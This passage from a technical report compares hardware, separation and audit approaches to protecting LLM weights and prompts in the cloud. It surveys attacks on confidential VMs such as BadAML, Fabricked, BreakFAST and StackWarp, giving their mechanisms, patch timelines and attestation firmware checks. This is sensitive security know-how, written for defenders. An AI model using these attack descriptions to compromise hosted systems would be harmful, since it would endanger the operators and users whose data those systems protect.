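- Nobody with physical access to the server attacks it.
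- The chip makers are honest and keep their signing keys secret.

Hurst (2026), in *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, supports confidential computing and has deployed it, but objects to the marketing claim that even the infrastructure provider cannot access the data. Hurst judges it a significant improvement against curious administrators and ordinary software break-ins, but only a partial defence against a well-resourced attacker who has physical access or knows how to exploit side channels.

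The industry's definition of confidential computing is also weaker than the marketing claims. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make access by the platform's owner no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". This is harder to achieve for more valuable model weights, because a thief can justify spending more to steal them.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic refer to the two highest security levels in a RAND report. Those levels call for confidential hardware that also resists physical attacks. Neither AMD nor Intel fully promises that, so the hardware view's most demanding use case needs more protection than they offer.

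### The separation view

Zvonko Kaiser, a systems engineer at NVIDIA, argued for separation at the Confidential Computing Summit on June 23, 2026. Kaiser knows the hardware view well. A year earlier, Kaiser was presenting confidential containers as a route to "trusted AI anywhere", according to Superuser, a site about open-source infrastructure. NVIDIA still recommends them in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, so the talk did not represent the company's position.

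In the slides, Kaiser (2026), in *If it's shared, it's vulnerable*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A customer's attestation covers only the resources allocated to that customer.
2. Beneath all the customers lie two things that no customer's attestation reaches. One is the silicon, including caches, memory buses and the links between chips. The other is the Kubernetes control plane.
3. Attackers can exploit the shared silicon while encryption and attestation work as intended. In the TDXRay attack, for example, researchers recovered a user's prompt from a confidential VM by observing the processor's cache.
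4. A shared control plane adds its own dangers. One etcd database holds every customer's secrets, and one leaked credential can open all of them. The scheduler can also place an attacker's program on the victim's machine, which is the position that attacks on the silicon require.
5. Each customer therefore needs its own node and its own control plane. A private control plane doesn't help if the cache is shared, and a private machine doesn't help if etcd is shared.

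Kaiser accepts that confidential containers protect the memory of a confidential VM. The slides list what these containers leave exposed in a Kubernetes cluster: the control plane's data, network traffic, storage access patterns, identity tokens, and measurements of timing and resource use. Kaiser asks who verifies each shared resource. If nobody does, the customer should count it as a remaining risk and not as part of the guarantee.

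In the abstract in the summit's programme, Kaiser (2026) said that attestation across several components, with a hardened layer around each shared one, would close the gaps. Kaiser's position in the slides is stricter. There is "no middle ground", and two customers either share a physical machine or they don't.

Kaiser's position assumes that:

- Neighbouring customers are the main attackers, or the customer also controls the software on the host.
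- Attempts to partition a shared chip will keep failing.
- The provider can be trusted to secure the physical machine.
- The customer can afford a whole machine and a whole control plane.

The last premise is less of an obstacle for LLMs than for most workloads, because large models often fill whole servers already. The extra cost falls mainly on gateways, routers and key services.

One possible compromise is Core Slicing, a 2023 Microsoft Research prototype that Kaiser mentions, which gives each customer its own physical processor cores. But cores on one chip can still share a memory bus, and under Kaiser's stricter rule, a single shared resource is enough to undo the separation.

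#### The count of 39 attacks

Kaiser supports the second premise with a count of 39 attacks on seven shared surfaces since 2023. The count includes named attacks and entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and is meant to exclude older work such as Spectre. A summary slide near the middle of the talk gives examples for each surface:

| Shared surface | Attacks counted | Named on the summary slide |
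|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes control plane | 3 | 3 |
| Hypervisor | 9 | 6 |
| Physical bus | 8 | 7 |
| Voltage and frequency | 4, but 2 on the summary slide | 2 |
| Internal processor state | 6 | 3 |
| Speculative execution | 2 | 2 |
| Cache | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 39, but 37 on the summary slide | 27 |

At least one entry, SEVered, which is listed under the hypervisor, doesn't belong. The attack dates from 2018, according to Hurst's timeline. It remapped a guest's memory pages under the first version of AMD's technology, and the page-ownership table in SEV-SNP exists to prevent that kind of remapping.

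More seriously, another slide lists all 39 as attacks on Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and their Arm equivalent, but several of the named attacks have other targets. PMPlease targets RISC-V processors, FROST identifies a user's applications from a browser tab by timing the disk, and SIGY targets Intel's older SGX. The three attacks in the control-plane row are escapes from containers through flaws in the Linux kernel. None of the three targets the API server, the scheduler or etcd, so the count is no evidence for the half of Kaiser's thesis that concerns the control plane.

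The slides contrast the 39 attacks with zero published attacks on two physically separate chips, Apple's Secure Enclave and Google's Titan M2. But these are small security processors that guard things like keys and fingerprints. They don't run programs from thousands of strangers, which may explain the lack of published attacks just as well as physical separation does. That lack is therefore little evidence about the security of a dedicated server running a large inference engine.

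The corrected list still shows that researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in shared hardware. Hurst's count of more than 50 attacks on trusted hardware environments since 2017 supports this. An operator can't estimate risk from either total, because neither measures how many of the vulnerabilities remain unfixed or how hard they are to exploit.

#### Which attacker a private machine keeps out

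An operator who rents a private machine no longer shares it with other customers, which rules out attacks such as L1TF Reloaded and VMScape, but must still trust the provider. Kaiser describes the attacker in TDXRay as another customer on the same processor, while Hurst describes it as the host. If Hurst is right, a private machine would not stop TDXRay, because the hypervisor is still there.

The same goes for BadAML. The slides describe how the host gives the guest malicious startup code, which then runs inside the guest's kernel. Kaiser concludes that this interface can never be removed, because a confidential VM has to boot through the hypervisor. A customer with a private machine can therefore claim to "trust only yourself", as Kaiser puts it, only by running the host software too. That usually means renting a bare physical server, and even then someone else controls physical access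 to it.

### The audit view

Matt Wilson of Amazon Web Services (AWS) spoke at the same summit and began from the opposite premise. In *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) says that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and that the engineer's task is to make that trust justified. Customers who take the hardware view have only moved their trust from the provider to the chip maker.

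AWS's definition of "confidential computing" fits this position. AWS defines it as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to protect customers' code and data from outside access, so a provider can offer it without asking customers to check an attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead adopt the industry consortium's definition, which requires a hardware environment that can attest to what it runs.

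#### How Nitro keeps Amazon's staff out

AWS's modern virtual machines run on the Nitro System, which AWS launched in 2017. Separate cards with their own processors handle network traffic and storage, and a security chip protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes. The remaining hypervisor does little more than allocate processors and memory. It has no shell or remote login through which an administrator could inspect the server.

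According to AWS, even its most privileged employees can maintain a server only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which can return customer data. When a rare fault appears, engineers therefore can't debug the affected machine and have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware. AWS would be unlikely to accept this inconvenience if the restriction weren't enforced.

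AWS supplements its technical controls with organisational ones. In its account of operator access, where "operator" means Amazon's own staff, AWS says it can trace every administrative action to a named person and that sensitive operations need approval from several people. Separate teams run the systems that grant access and the systems that monitor it. The service terms also commit AWS to these restrictions, so a customer has a legal claim if they fail.

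AWS has extended the approach to higher-level services. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* describes a Kubernetes control plane that Amazon's staff cannot log in to, with audit logs that show customers what those staff do through the cluster's API. Customers are generally still responsible for configuring their own worker nodes. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, every model on its Bedrock service runs on an inference engine called Mantle. Mantle is also designed to give AWS staff no technical means of reaching customer data, according to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*.

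#### What the outside reviewers checked

AWS commissioned the security company NCC Group to examine seven claims about Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French edition of the report, found that the design fully supports all seven:

- No employee can log in to the host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content on the host.
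- No employee can reach content on the server's local storage or on encrypted network disks.
- No employee can read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and authorisation.
- AWS logs every such command.
- Hosts run only tested and signed software, which no employee can install directly.

The reviewers also examined how much harm an authorised employee could do. Access tokens expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect in a given period. Redford and Kuan compare the worst case to a small hardware failure. They also argue that AWS has no commercial reason to let its employees see customer data and good reasons to prevent it.

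Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes the report's conclusion that NCC Group "found no gaps" as a matter of design. For the report, Redford and Kuan relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on internal documents, and ran no hands-on tests. Their review did not cover the hypervisor's code, the firmware, the Nitro cards, the wider control services or physical security. They state that they cannot confirm that what AWS built matches the design it showed them.

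They also give no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or under coercion. AWS says that its systems protect customer data even from coerced disclosure. The review supports this only to the extent that the 2023 design contained no command an employee could use to comply with such a demand.

AWS has since started to address the gap between design and code. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component of the hypervisor that alone controls access to customers' memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this component keeps virtual machines' data confidential and intact. According to Wilson, the computer-checked proof is 330,000 lines long. The proof covers the commands that create, run and shut down a VM. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, so it does not cover processor flaws. At its general release in 2026, the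 component ran on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own processor. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

This is much stronger evidence than an interview. A customer still has to take AWS's word that the verified code is the code on its server, unless AWS offers an attestation that someone outside AWS can verify. Here the audit view needs attestation, which the hardware view also relies on.

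#### ANSSI's advice

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has no cloud service to sell, and it too concludes that customers cannot do without a trustworthy provider. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) recommends confidential VMs as an additional layer of defence, but not as protection from a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Its advice depends on the attacker:

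| Attacker | ANSSI's advice |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Ordinary VMs should isolate customers adequately; switch on confidential VMs as well |
| A malicious administrator | Confidential computing is the only hardware protection on the market, but don't rely on it if the provider may be hostile |
| Someone with physical access | Use a provider you trust, or your own hardware in a secured building |
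| The chip maker or its supply chain | Confidential computing offers no protection |

The first row contradicts Kaiser, who considers it unacceptable for customers who distrust each other to share a machine. The second row contradicts the stronger claims of the hardware view, and ANSSI gives three reasons for the position in that row.

An attested confidential VM can still contain provider code, such as the firmware that starts it, and the customer often can't inspect or replace that code. In October 2025, ANSSI judged that no cloud offering let a customer verify every step from firmware to application. It noted that customers with expert engineers could already set up this verification on bare physical servers.

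Second, guest software needs hardening, because a hostile host can send it unexpected interrupts or malformed data while acting as a device. Several published attacks have worked this way.

The third and most practical reason is that few customers use only virtual machines they control. Most also use the provider's databases, identity systems and key services, which puts the provider back into the trusted base. ANSSI advises treating "confidential services", which the provider runs for many customers at once, with the same caution as the ordinary versions, because no customer can meaningfully attest them.

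The paper doesn't assess Nitro, so none of this is an endorsement of it. ANSSI asks customers to choose a provider over which they have strong guarantees or means of control, and a provider's own account of its internal restrictions may not meet that standard.

The audit view as a whole has these premises:

- At least one provider deserves trust, and customers can recognise it.
- What the provider runs matches what the reviewers saw, and continues to do so.
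- The danger comes from individual employees or intruders, not from the company's management or a government that can compel it.
- Logs and approval by several people catch abuses that the technical limits miss.

Whether the view suits an operator depends on the third premise. Nitro offers a great deal to a business that fears a curious technician, but much less to a government that fears another government's power over the provider, however good the engineering is.

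### Who has adopted which view

Several companies have built services on the hardware view. Signal, the messaging app, was an early case outside AI: it used Intel's SGX to match users' contacts without its own servers learning who knows whom, as Hurst recounts. Hurst also describes Confer, an AI chat service from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike. The services below differ in how much an outsider can check:

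| Service | Main approach | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Hardware, on Apple's own chips | Apple publishes every production build in a public log, and devices refuse servers whose measurement is not in it |
| Google Private AI Compute | Hardware, with AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Attestation reports, but OpenPcc found neither source code nor binaries to compare them with |
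| Confer | Hardware | Attestation reports |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted tier | Hardware, in a deployment for one customer | An attestation report with every reply; Cohere plans to publish the serving software |
| Amazon EKS | Audit | NCC Group's design review, plus logs of AWS staff's actions on the cluster's API |
| Amazon Bedrock | Audit | AWS's published account of the design |

Cohere launched its encrypted tier on September 16, 2026, at no extra charge. It pairs confidential VMs from Intel or AMD with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and registers the expected measurements with an attestation service that Intel runs. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on each request or only when the machine starts. If Cohere publishes its software and customers check the attestation reports, ANSSI's objection to services that nobody can attest would be much weaker here.

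No service in the table fully follows Kaiser's rule. Cohere comes closest because it gives each customer a dedicated deployment, but that deployment may still share a physical machine or control plane with other customers.

Operators can combine the views. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how customers can build attestable machine images that shut out their own administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite Nitro as an example of restricted staff access, though they acknowledge that such restrictions are hard for outsiders to verify. For sensitive work, ANSSI draws on all three views, advising customers to use confidential computing on dedicated hardware from a provider they trust.

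### Six questions that divide the views

Evidence about actual attacks and defences can support or weaken each view. People who hold these views made some of the predictions below, and the others follow from the views' premises.

| Question | Hardware view | Separation view | Audit view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a malicious host break into a confidential VM by software? | Only through flaws that the chip maker can fix, after which attestation shows who has installed the fix | Yes, repeatedly, because the guest has to boot through the host's hypervisor | Yes, if the attacker is determined, so the provider must prevent anyone from turning the host against its guests |
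| What can the host learn without breaking in? | Some timing and access patterns, which careful programming can keep from revealing much | Potentially whole prompts, for anyone who shares the cache | A good deal in principle, but staff have no tools with which to watch |
| Does the protection extend to the GPUs? | Yes, if the GPU is in confidential mode and somebody checks its report | Only if one customer has the GPUs and the links between them to itself | Yes, if the provider's restrictions cover the whole server |
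| Does attestation prove where the model runs? | It proves that a genuine chip runs the expected code, provided that nobody has stolen the signing keys | It does not show who else shares the machine | Not alone; customers also need contracts, inspections and control of the building |
| Can a hostile orchestrator be limited to denial of service? | Yes, if each node refuses programs that are not on a signed list | Not while customers share it, so each needs its own | Restrictions keep the provider's staff out, but the customer's own administrators keep their powers |
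| What if the gateway, the key service or the cloud account is taken over? | Data stay safe if encryption reaches into the confidential VM and the key service is out of the attacker's reach | The damage spreads to everyone who shares the component | The provider's controls don't help against a thief with the customer's own credentials |

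## Can a malicious host break into a confidential VM by software?

A malicious host can break into a confidential VM by software if the server or the guest lacks the right patches. Since 2024, researchers have found several ways for a host to take over a confidential VM, or to forge its attestation report, without opening the server. The attacker in this research controls the hypervisor and sometimes the boot firmware. AMD and Intel promise protection against that attacker, so these attacks break their guarantee.

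A host that breaks into a confidential VM regains the powers it has over an ordinary VM, and one that forges an attestation report can obtain the key that decrypts the model weights.

The attacks exploit three assumptions that turned out to be false:

- The guest can safely process whatever the host sends it (Heckler, WeSee and BadAML).
- When AMD's security processor writes to memory, the data arrives there (Fabricked and BreakFAST).
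- A setting that the host changes for itself doesn't affect a guest on the same processor core (StackWarp).

### Inputs that the guest has to accept

A confidential VM keeps the host out of its private memory, but it still depends on the host's hypervisor to deliver interrupts, provide disks and network cards, and report what hardware the VM has.

In 2024, two attacks from ETH Zurich showed that a malicious host can break into a confidential VM using only interrupts. An interrupt makes a processor pause its current program and run a kernel routine, for example when a network packet arrives. One of them, Heckler, injected the interrupt that old 32-bit Linux programs use to request a service from the kernel. Only a program inside the guest should be able to raise this interrupt. The kernel handled the false request and left its result in a register that the paused program was using. With the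 right timing, this turned a failed password check into a successful one. The researchers used Heckler to bypass OpenSSH's login check and sudo, which controls administrator rights. The attack worked against both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX.

WeSee used a malicious host to send the guest's kernel a fake signal that an instruction needs the hypervisor's help. This type of signal exists only on AMD's confidential VMs. The kernel responds by copying data between the guest's private registers and memory shared with the host. By choosing when to send the signal, the host could read and write the guest's kernel memory.

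Linux developers responded to both attacks by changing how the guest kernel handles these signals, so a VM image with an old kernel lacks the fix.

#### BadAML

At startup, the host also gives the guest a set of ACPI (Advanced Configuration and Power Interface) tables, which describe the virtual machine's processors, devices and power controls. Some contain small programs in a bytecode called AML, which the guest's kernel runs. The manufacturer supplies these programs on a physical computer, but a virtual machine gets them from the hypervisor, which the attacker controls in this threat model.

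*BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a malicious AML program to insert code into the guest kernel's memory. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the guest's own kernel carries out the write. The attestation result is also unchanged, so the machine still passes the key service's check. The attack worked on Linux and Windows guests, and it doesn't depend on a flaw in any particular processor.

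The danger of letting AML programs reach the kernel's own memory was known before anyone used it against confidential VMs. Biesheuvel (2020), in *[RFC PATCH] arm64/acpi*, proposed that Linux on Arm processors block such access, which seemed to have no valid use.

Meyer (2026), in *Reproducing and mitigating BadAML*, compares the remedies. Meyer works on Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems that runs each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential VM, and reproduced the attack against it. The options were:

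- Switch ACPI off, or have the guest's firmware discard the host's tables. This ends the attack, but the guest may then fail to find its additional processors and its PCI devices. An LLM server needs both, since its GPUs are normally PCI devices. The operator could build fixed tables into the firmware, but the guest could then use only the hardware listed there.
- Measure the tables and include the result in attestation. The tables vary with the memory size, the number of processors and the devices. The verifier therefore needs either a long list of acceptable measurements or software that can interpret the tables.
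- Filter the tables in the guest's firmware. Edgeless tried this and gave up. The filter grew complicated, and the host's tools could still lead to changes in a table after the check.
- Let AML programs run, but only on memory that the guest shares with the host. Before each access, the kernel looks up whether the page is private. If it is, a read returns zero and a write has no effect.

The last option is a sandbox. An attacker can still run AML code inside it, but the code can access only memory that the host could already read and change. Takekoshi and colleagues designed the sandbox and found it effective on 18 confidential VM instances from real clouds.

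Contrast adopted a simpler version. GitLab's *GHSA-g9ww-x58f-9g6m* (2026) reproduces Contrast's advisory, dated March 26, 2026. The copy in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29914 · Go · Github.Com/Edgelesssys/Contrast* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10 and lists the attack as first published in 2024. Contrast therefore remained exposed for more than a year after the attack became public.

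In April 2026, Foing, in *[PATCH] ACPI*, proposed a similar guard in the standard Linux kernel for AMD and Intel guests. It refuses access if the page is private or if the lookup fails. Linux maintainers had not merged the patch by June 2026, and the mailing-list thread had no replies. At the end of July, Contrast was still adding its sandbox to the kernel. An operator who builds a VM image from an ordinary Linux distribution shouldn't assume that it contains either guard.

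The chip makers favour measuring the tables. Intel's guest firmware could do this before BadAML became public, using TDX's extra measurement registers, and Contrast's advisory lists its Intel platforms as unaffected. The protection works only if the verifier also checks those registers. AMD advises customers to measure or sanitise the tables, and suggests a virtual security chip or COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source helper program that runs inside the confidential VM. Meyer objects that COCONUT-SVSM isn't ready for production and that clouds don't generally offer it. The sandbox is therefore the practical remedy for most operators on AMD machines.

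### Misdirected writes inside the chip

Fabricked and BreakFAST attack the processor's internal wiring, and a hardened guest kernel doesn't stop them. An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in this network determine whether requests for each address go to memory or to a device, such as a network card.

#### Fabricked

When a server starts, AMD's security processor sets the routing rules for memory. The boot firmware then sets the rules for devices and sends the security processor a request to lock them. AMD doesn't trust the boot firmware, because the motherboard maker supplies it and large cloud providers often design their own boards.

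In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found two weaknesses that are dangerous together. The security processor didn't check whether the rules were locked. The network also applied the device rules to the security processor's memory requests before it applied the memory rules.

The attack targets the page-ownership table, which stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's pages. The table sits in ordinary memory, and the security processor must fill it in before the server can run confidential VMs. If altered boot firmware leaves the rules that route addresses to devices unlocked, the hypervisor can add a rule that covers the table's address. The security processor's writes then go where no device answers, and the internal network discards them. Setup finishes without an error, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand, including the entries that should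 protect the table itself, so the hypervisor can keep editing it.

Memory encryption still works at this point, and the host can't simply read the guest. The researchers got around it in two ways.

The first switches on debug mode, in which the security processor decrypts a guest's memory at the hypervisor's request. Whether a guest allows debugging depends on one bit in an encrypted page of settings. The attacker can't read this page but can now overwrite it. Any change to the encrypted block makes it decrypt to unpredictable bits, so each try has a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. The chance of success within *n* tries is

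P(*n*) = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

and the expected number of tries is two. Over 1,006 runs, the team needed 1.97 tries and 1.59 milliseconds on average. The guest doesn't notice the failed tries. Its attestation report, which it requested earlier, correctly showed that debugging was off.

The second way is to forge the attestation report. The same page of settings holds the guest's measurement, and the security processor encrypts these pages with one key until the server restarts. The attacker can therefore start a genuine image, copy its encrypted measurement, and paste it over an altered image's measurement. The security processor then signs a report with the value that the verifier expects, and the attack worked every time.

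Fabricked needs no physical access, but the attacker has to control the boot firmware as well as the hypervisor. A tenant who escapes from a VM controls only the hypervisor at first. Some servers have a separate chip that blocks unsigned boot firmware, which would make it harder for the tenant to take over the firmware too. The chip doesn't stop a provider that signs its own firmware.

The team ran the experiments on a single server with a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation. They had no suitable board for older generations and didn't try the attack on rented cloud machines because faulty firmware might have disabled them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for the older 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, so operators with those processors should install the update too.

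#### BreakFAST

A month after Fabricked became public, an overlapping team at ETH Zurich published an attack that requires control of only the hypervisor. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST* that AMD's chips rank requests by privilege from 0, the highest, to 7. The security processor has level 0 and the hypervisor has level 7, so the hypervisor can't change the chip's most sensitive settings. But it can request routine services from the security processor, such as moving a guest's memory page.

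The attacker makes one of the chip's internal components respond at the same address as a memory page, then asks the security processor for a service on that page. The processor issues an ordinary memory write, but the write goes to the component's settings with level 0 privileges. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy attack because a privileged part of the system acts on behalf of an unprivileged one.

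Repeating the trick gave the team control of the network that configures the whole chip. They used it to switch off the check that keeps devices away from guest memory. With that check off, they forged attestation and enabled debug mode, as Fabricked does. BreakFAST succeeded every time, took 1 to 25 milliseconds and required no knowledge of the victim. The team's summary, *BreakFAST* (2026), confirms the attack on both Zen 4 and Zen 5.

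| | Fabricked | BreakFAST |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Hypervisor |
| What happens to the security processor's writes | The network discards them | They change the chip's own settings |
| Protection that fails first | Page-ownership table | Check on device access to memory |
| Tested on | Zen 5 | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| AMD's severity score | 5.9 | 8.5 for the worse of two flaws |

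AMD (2026) warns that the worse flaw (CVE-2025-61972) could let an attacker run code on the security processor, though the researchers didn't need to do so.

An earlier attack, RMPocalypse, published in October 2025, also exploited the moment when the security processor sets up the ownership table. Giersfeld and colleagues regard Fabricked and BreakFAST as the first two in a class of attacks in which the hypervisor misconfigures the chip's internal network. They propose specific fixes as a stopgap, and also deeper design changes, such as having the security processor use its highest privilege only when a task requires it. Their diagnosis is plausible, given three attacks with related causes in about seven months.

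### A setting that two threads share

Many server processors can run two threads at once on each physical core, which AMD calls simultaneous multithreading (SMT) and Intel calls hyperthreading. The host can therefore run its own code on one thread of a core while a confidential VM uses the other.

Programs keep local data and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position in it. AMD's processors have a "stack engine" that speeds up changes to this register. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, describes an undocumented bit that switches the engine on and off. The processor doesn't correctly coordinate that switch between the two halves of a core. When a guest is running on one half, the host can flip the bit on the other half and move the guest's stack pointer by an amount it controls. A program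 in the guest then reads the wrong data or returns to the wrong instruction.

The team found the flaw on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. In four demonstrations on SEV-SNP guests, they recovered an RSA private key, bypassed OpenSSH's password check, and gained higher privileges in two ways. In an LLM service, the private key could be the one the VM uses to prove its identity to users, and administrator rights would let the attacker read everything else in the VM's memory.

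AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw (CVE-2025-29943) at only 3.2 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 on a newer one. Both scores were calculated with no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery of a private key. SecurityWeek may be right that the attack is unlikely in practice, but an unlikely attack can still be severe.

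AMD has fixed the flaw with new microcode, low-level instructions that a processor loads to correct its behaviour. CISPA says hosts can load the patch while running. In idw's *StackWarp* (2026), CISPA's Ruiyi Zhang also advises operators of affected hosts to plan to temporarily disable hyperthreading for VMs that need especially strong integrity.

A customer who distrusts the host can't count on it to follow that advice. But AMD's attestation report includes the guest policy, which shows whether the VM may run with SMT, so the key service can withhold keys from any VM whose policy allows it. Running without SMT reduces the operator's computing capacity somewhat.

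### Intel's record

Most of the attacks above target AMD's processors, but that isn't good evidence that Intel's are safer. Heckler broke into guests on both. Foing's proposed defense against BadAML also covers Intel's TDX, because the attack remains a danger there when nobody checks the measured tables.

TDX has also had serious flaws. Google reviewed TDX 1.5 jointly with Intel and found five vulnerabilities in the software that manages confidential VMs. One of them, CVE-2025-30513, affected the feature for moving a running VM to another server. A hostile host could make the VM debuggable during the move and then read its decrypted state. The debug-mode attack in Fabricked achieves the same result by a different method. Intel fixed the flaw before Google published the review.

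This comparison leaves out other recent attacks on TDX, such as TDXRay, which observes a guest without breaking into it, and DDRop, which needs a device on the memory bus.

No one has shown an equivalent of Fabricked or BreakFAST on Intel. Intel doesn't trust boot firmware either, and uses signed modules and microcode to check how the firmware has configured the machine. In an earlier review, Google Project Zero examined the threat of malicious boot firmware to TDX and found no weaknesses. Schlüter and colleagues point out that the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

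The same obstacle shaped their own research. They initially considered both Intel and AMD, but soon found it infeasible to analyze Intel's checking mechanism because it is proprietary and undocumented. They continued with AMD, which has published documentation and source code for some of its firmware. AMD's openness therefore explains part of the difference in published attacks, though nobody can say how much. *BreakFAST* calls it an open question whether Intel's or Arm's internal networks have similar flaws.

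### How long the patches took

Supporters of the hardware view can reply that these are bugs, and that chip makers fix bugs. The dates support them up to a point:

| Attack | Researchers reported it | Fix for servers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Before the fix; exact date not published by AMD | June 30 to July 14, 2025 | January 15, 2026 |
| Fabricked | August 3, 2025 | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 |
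| BreakFAST | September 26, 2025 | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | May 12, 2026 |
| BadAML | Not applicable to a single maker | March 26, 2026, in Contrast; not in standard Linux by June 2026 | 2024 |

AMD took 115 to 134 days to fix Fabricked on its main server processors and 61 to 80 days to fix BreakFAST. The same firmware packages fixed both. For all three AMD flaws, the fix existed months before the attack became public. BadAML became public before a fix existed, because no single company was responsible for the weakness.

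The third column shows when AMD released its fixes, which didn't protect anyone until later. AMD sends firmware fixes to server makers, which build them into an update for each motherboard. The provider then has to install the update. For the RMPocalypse flaw, *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, from the German server company Thomas-Krenn, lists the required firmware version for every affected board the company sells.

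The months of secrecy also create a problem specific to confidential computing. Researchers normally tell the parties who can install a patch before they tell the public, but here those parties include the cloud providers, whom confidential computing treats as possible attackers. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They told only AMD and left it to coordinate with everyone else. From late November 2025 until April 2026, a provider could have compared the old and new firmware and perhaps worked out the flaw, while customers had no particular reason to insist on the new version.

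### Refusing machines with old firmware

A customer can use AMD's attestation report to check whether the provider has installed a patch. The report gives separate version numbers for several pieces of firmware, including the security processor's bootloader, its operating system (labelled TEE), the SEV-SNP firmware (SNP) and the microcode. AMD's notices list the lowest safe version for each processor series, and the key service can require that version or later before it releases a key.

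For a standard processor in the EPYC 9005 series, the notices on the three AMD attacks lead to this rule, with numbers in hexadecimal:

release the key only if SNP ≥ 5, TEE ≥ 2 and microcode ≥ 51

The first condition covers Fabricked, the second covers BreakFAST (according to AMD's notice as of May 19, 2026), and the third covers StackWarp. Checking only one isn't enough, because a host may have updated its microcode but not its other firmware.

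The required SNP version depends on the processor series. Version 5 is recent enough on the 9005 series, but the 9004 series needs at least 1C. On the 7003 series, the verifier must also check a separate "mitigation bit" for Fabricked. AMD gives no attestation value for StackWarp on the 8004 series.

A host that uses Fabricked to forge the measurement can't also forge the firmware version numbers. Fabricked changes the measurement in the guest's settings page, but the signing key still depends on the firmware versions, so the verifier can see that the firmware is old. Even if an attacker used BreakFAST to run code on an outdated security processor, AMD's scheme should limit them to the signing key for the old version.

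Without the version check, the key service may accept a forged measurement from a vulnerable machine, and every other check in its policy becomes unreliable.

Attestation has three practical weaknesses. First, customers depend on AMD for the correct attestation values. AMD published its StackWarp notice on January 15, 2026, but did not add the attestation values until February 27. After Google researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, AMD needed a further firmware update on some machines before attestation could show that the microcode fix was in place.

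If a service checks attestation only at startup, a VM that received its keys in October 2025 may still be running on firmware that was later found to be vulnerable. Raising the minimum firmware version affects only future key releases, so the operator also has to move such VMs to updated machines and replace any secrets the host could have taken.

Finally, a strict policy can lock the operator out of its own weights. If the provider is slow to update its servers, the key service will not release the keys to any available server. The operator must then accept downtime or lower the minimum. A malicious provider would therefore have a motive to delay updates.

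### What a patch can't remove

The patches fix specific vulnerabilities, but the host still has to deliver interrupts, describe the hardware, assign memory and configure the machine at startup, and these roles made the attacks possible. Kaiser's argument for separation is right on this point, since a guest can't boot without some of these inputs.

The interfaces can be made safer. Contrast's sandbox keeps AML but blocks its access to private memory. AMD's SEV-SNP design includes optional modes that limit which interrupts a hypervisor can inject. Both are stronger than a fix for one malicious input because they restrict a whole class of inputs.

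The internal network is harder to assess. AMD attributes Fabricked to the missing check on the lock, and a firmware update can add that check. The other weakness is that device rules take priority over memory rules for the security processor's requests. This may lie in the hardware, and Schlüter and colleagues couldn't determine whether correcting it would take a small change or a new generation of processors. The lock, once in place, stops this attack, but a later attack could exploit the same weakness if it found another way to change the rules.

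Heckler, WeSee and BadAML need fixes in the guest's operating system, which is the operator's responsibility. The hardware view, that a host can break in only through flaws the chip maker can fix, therefore needs amending. Attestation still helps, because the kernel is part of the VM's measured image, and a key service can require an image with a hardened kernel.

A private server, the remedy proposed under the separation view, does little against these attacks because they all start from the host. The earlier verdict on software interference by the host was "open", and it can now be narrowed: confidential computing stops the known attacks only if the key service checks the firmware versions and the guest's image restricts what the host's inputs can do.

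Neither check helps against a flaw that the chip maker hasn't fixed yet. Until it does, an operator depends on how hard the provider makes it for anyone to run an altered hypervisor or install altered boot firmware. Limits on staff access, such as Amazon's, help against individual employees.

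## What can the host learn without breaking in?

A host that can't break into a confidential VM can still watch it run. On Intel's processors, this is enough to recover many users' prompts word for word. In the TDXRay attack (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy), the host observed only which parts of its guest's encrypted memory the processor used, and in what order. The attack doesn't depend on a bug that a firmware update could fix.

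### What memory encryption leaves visible

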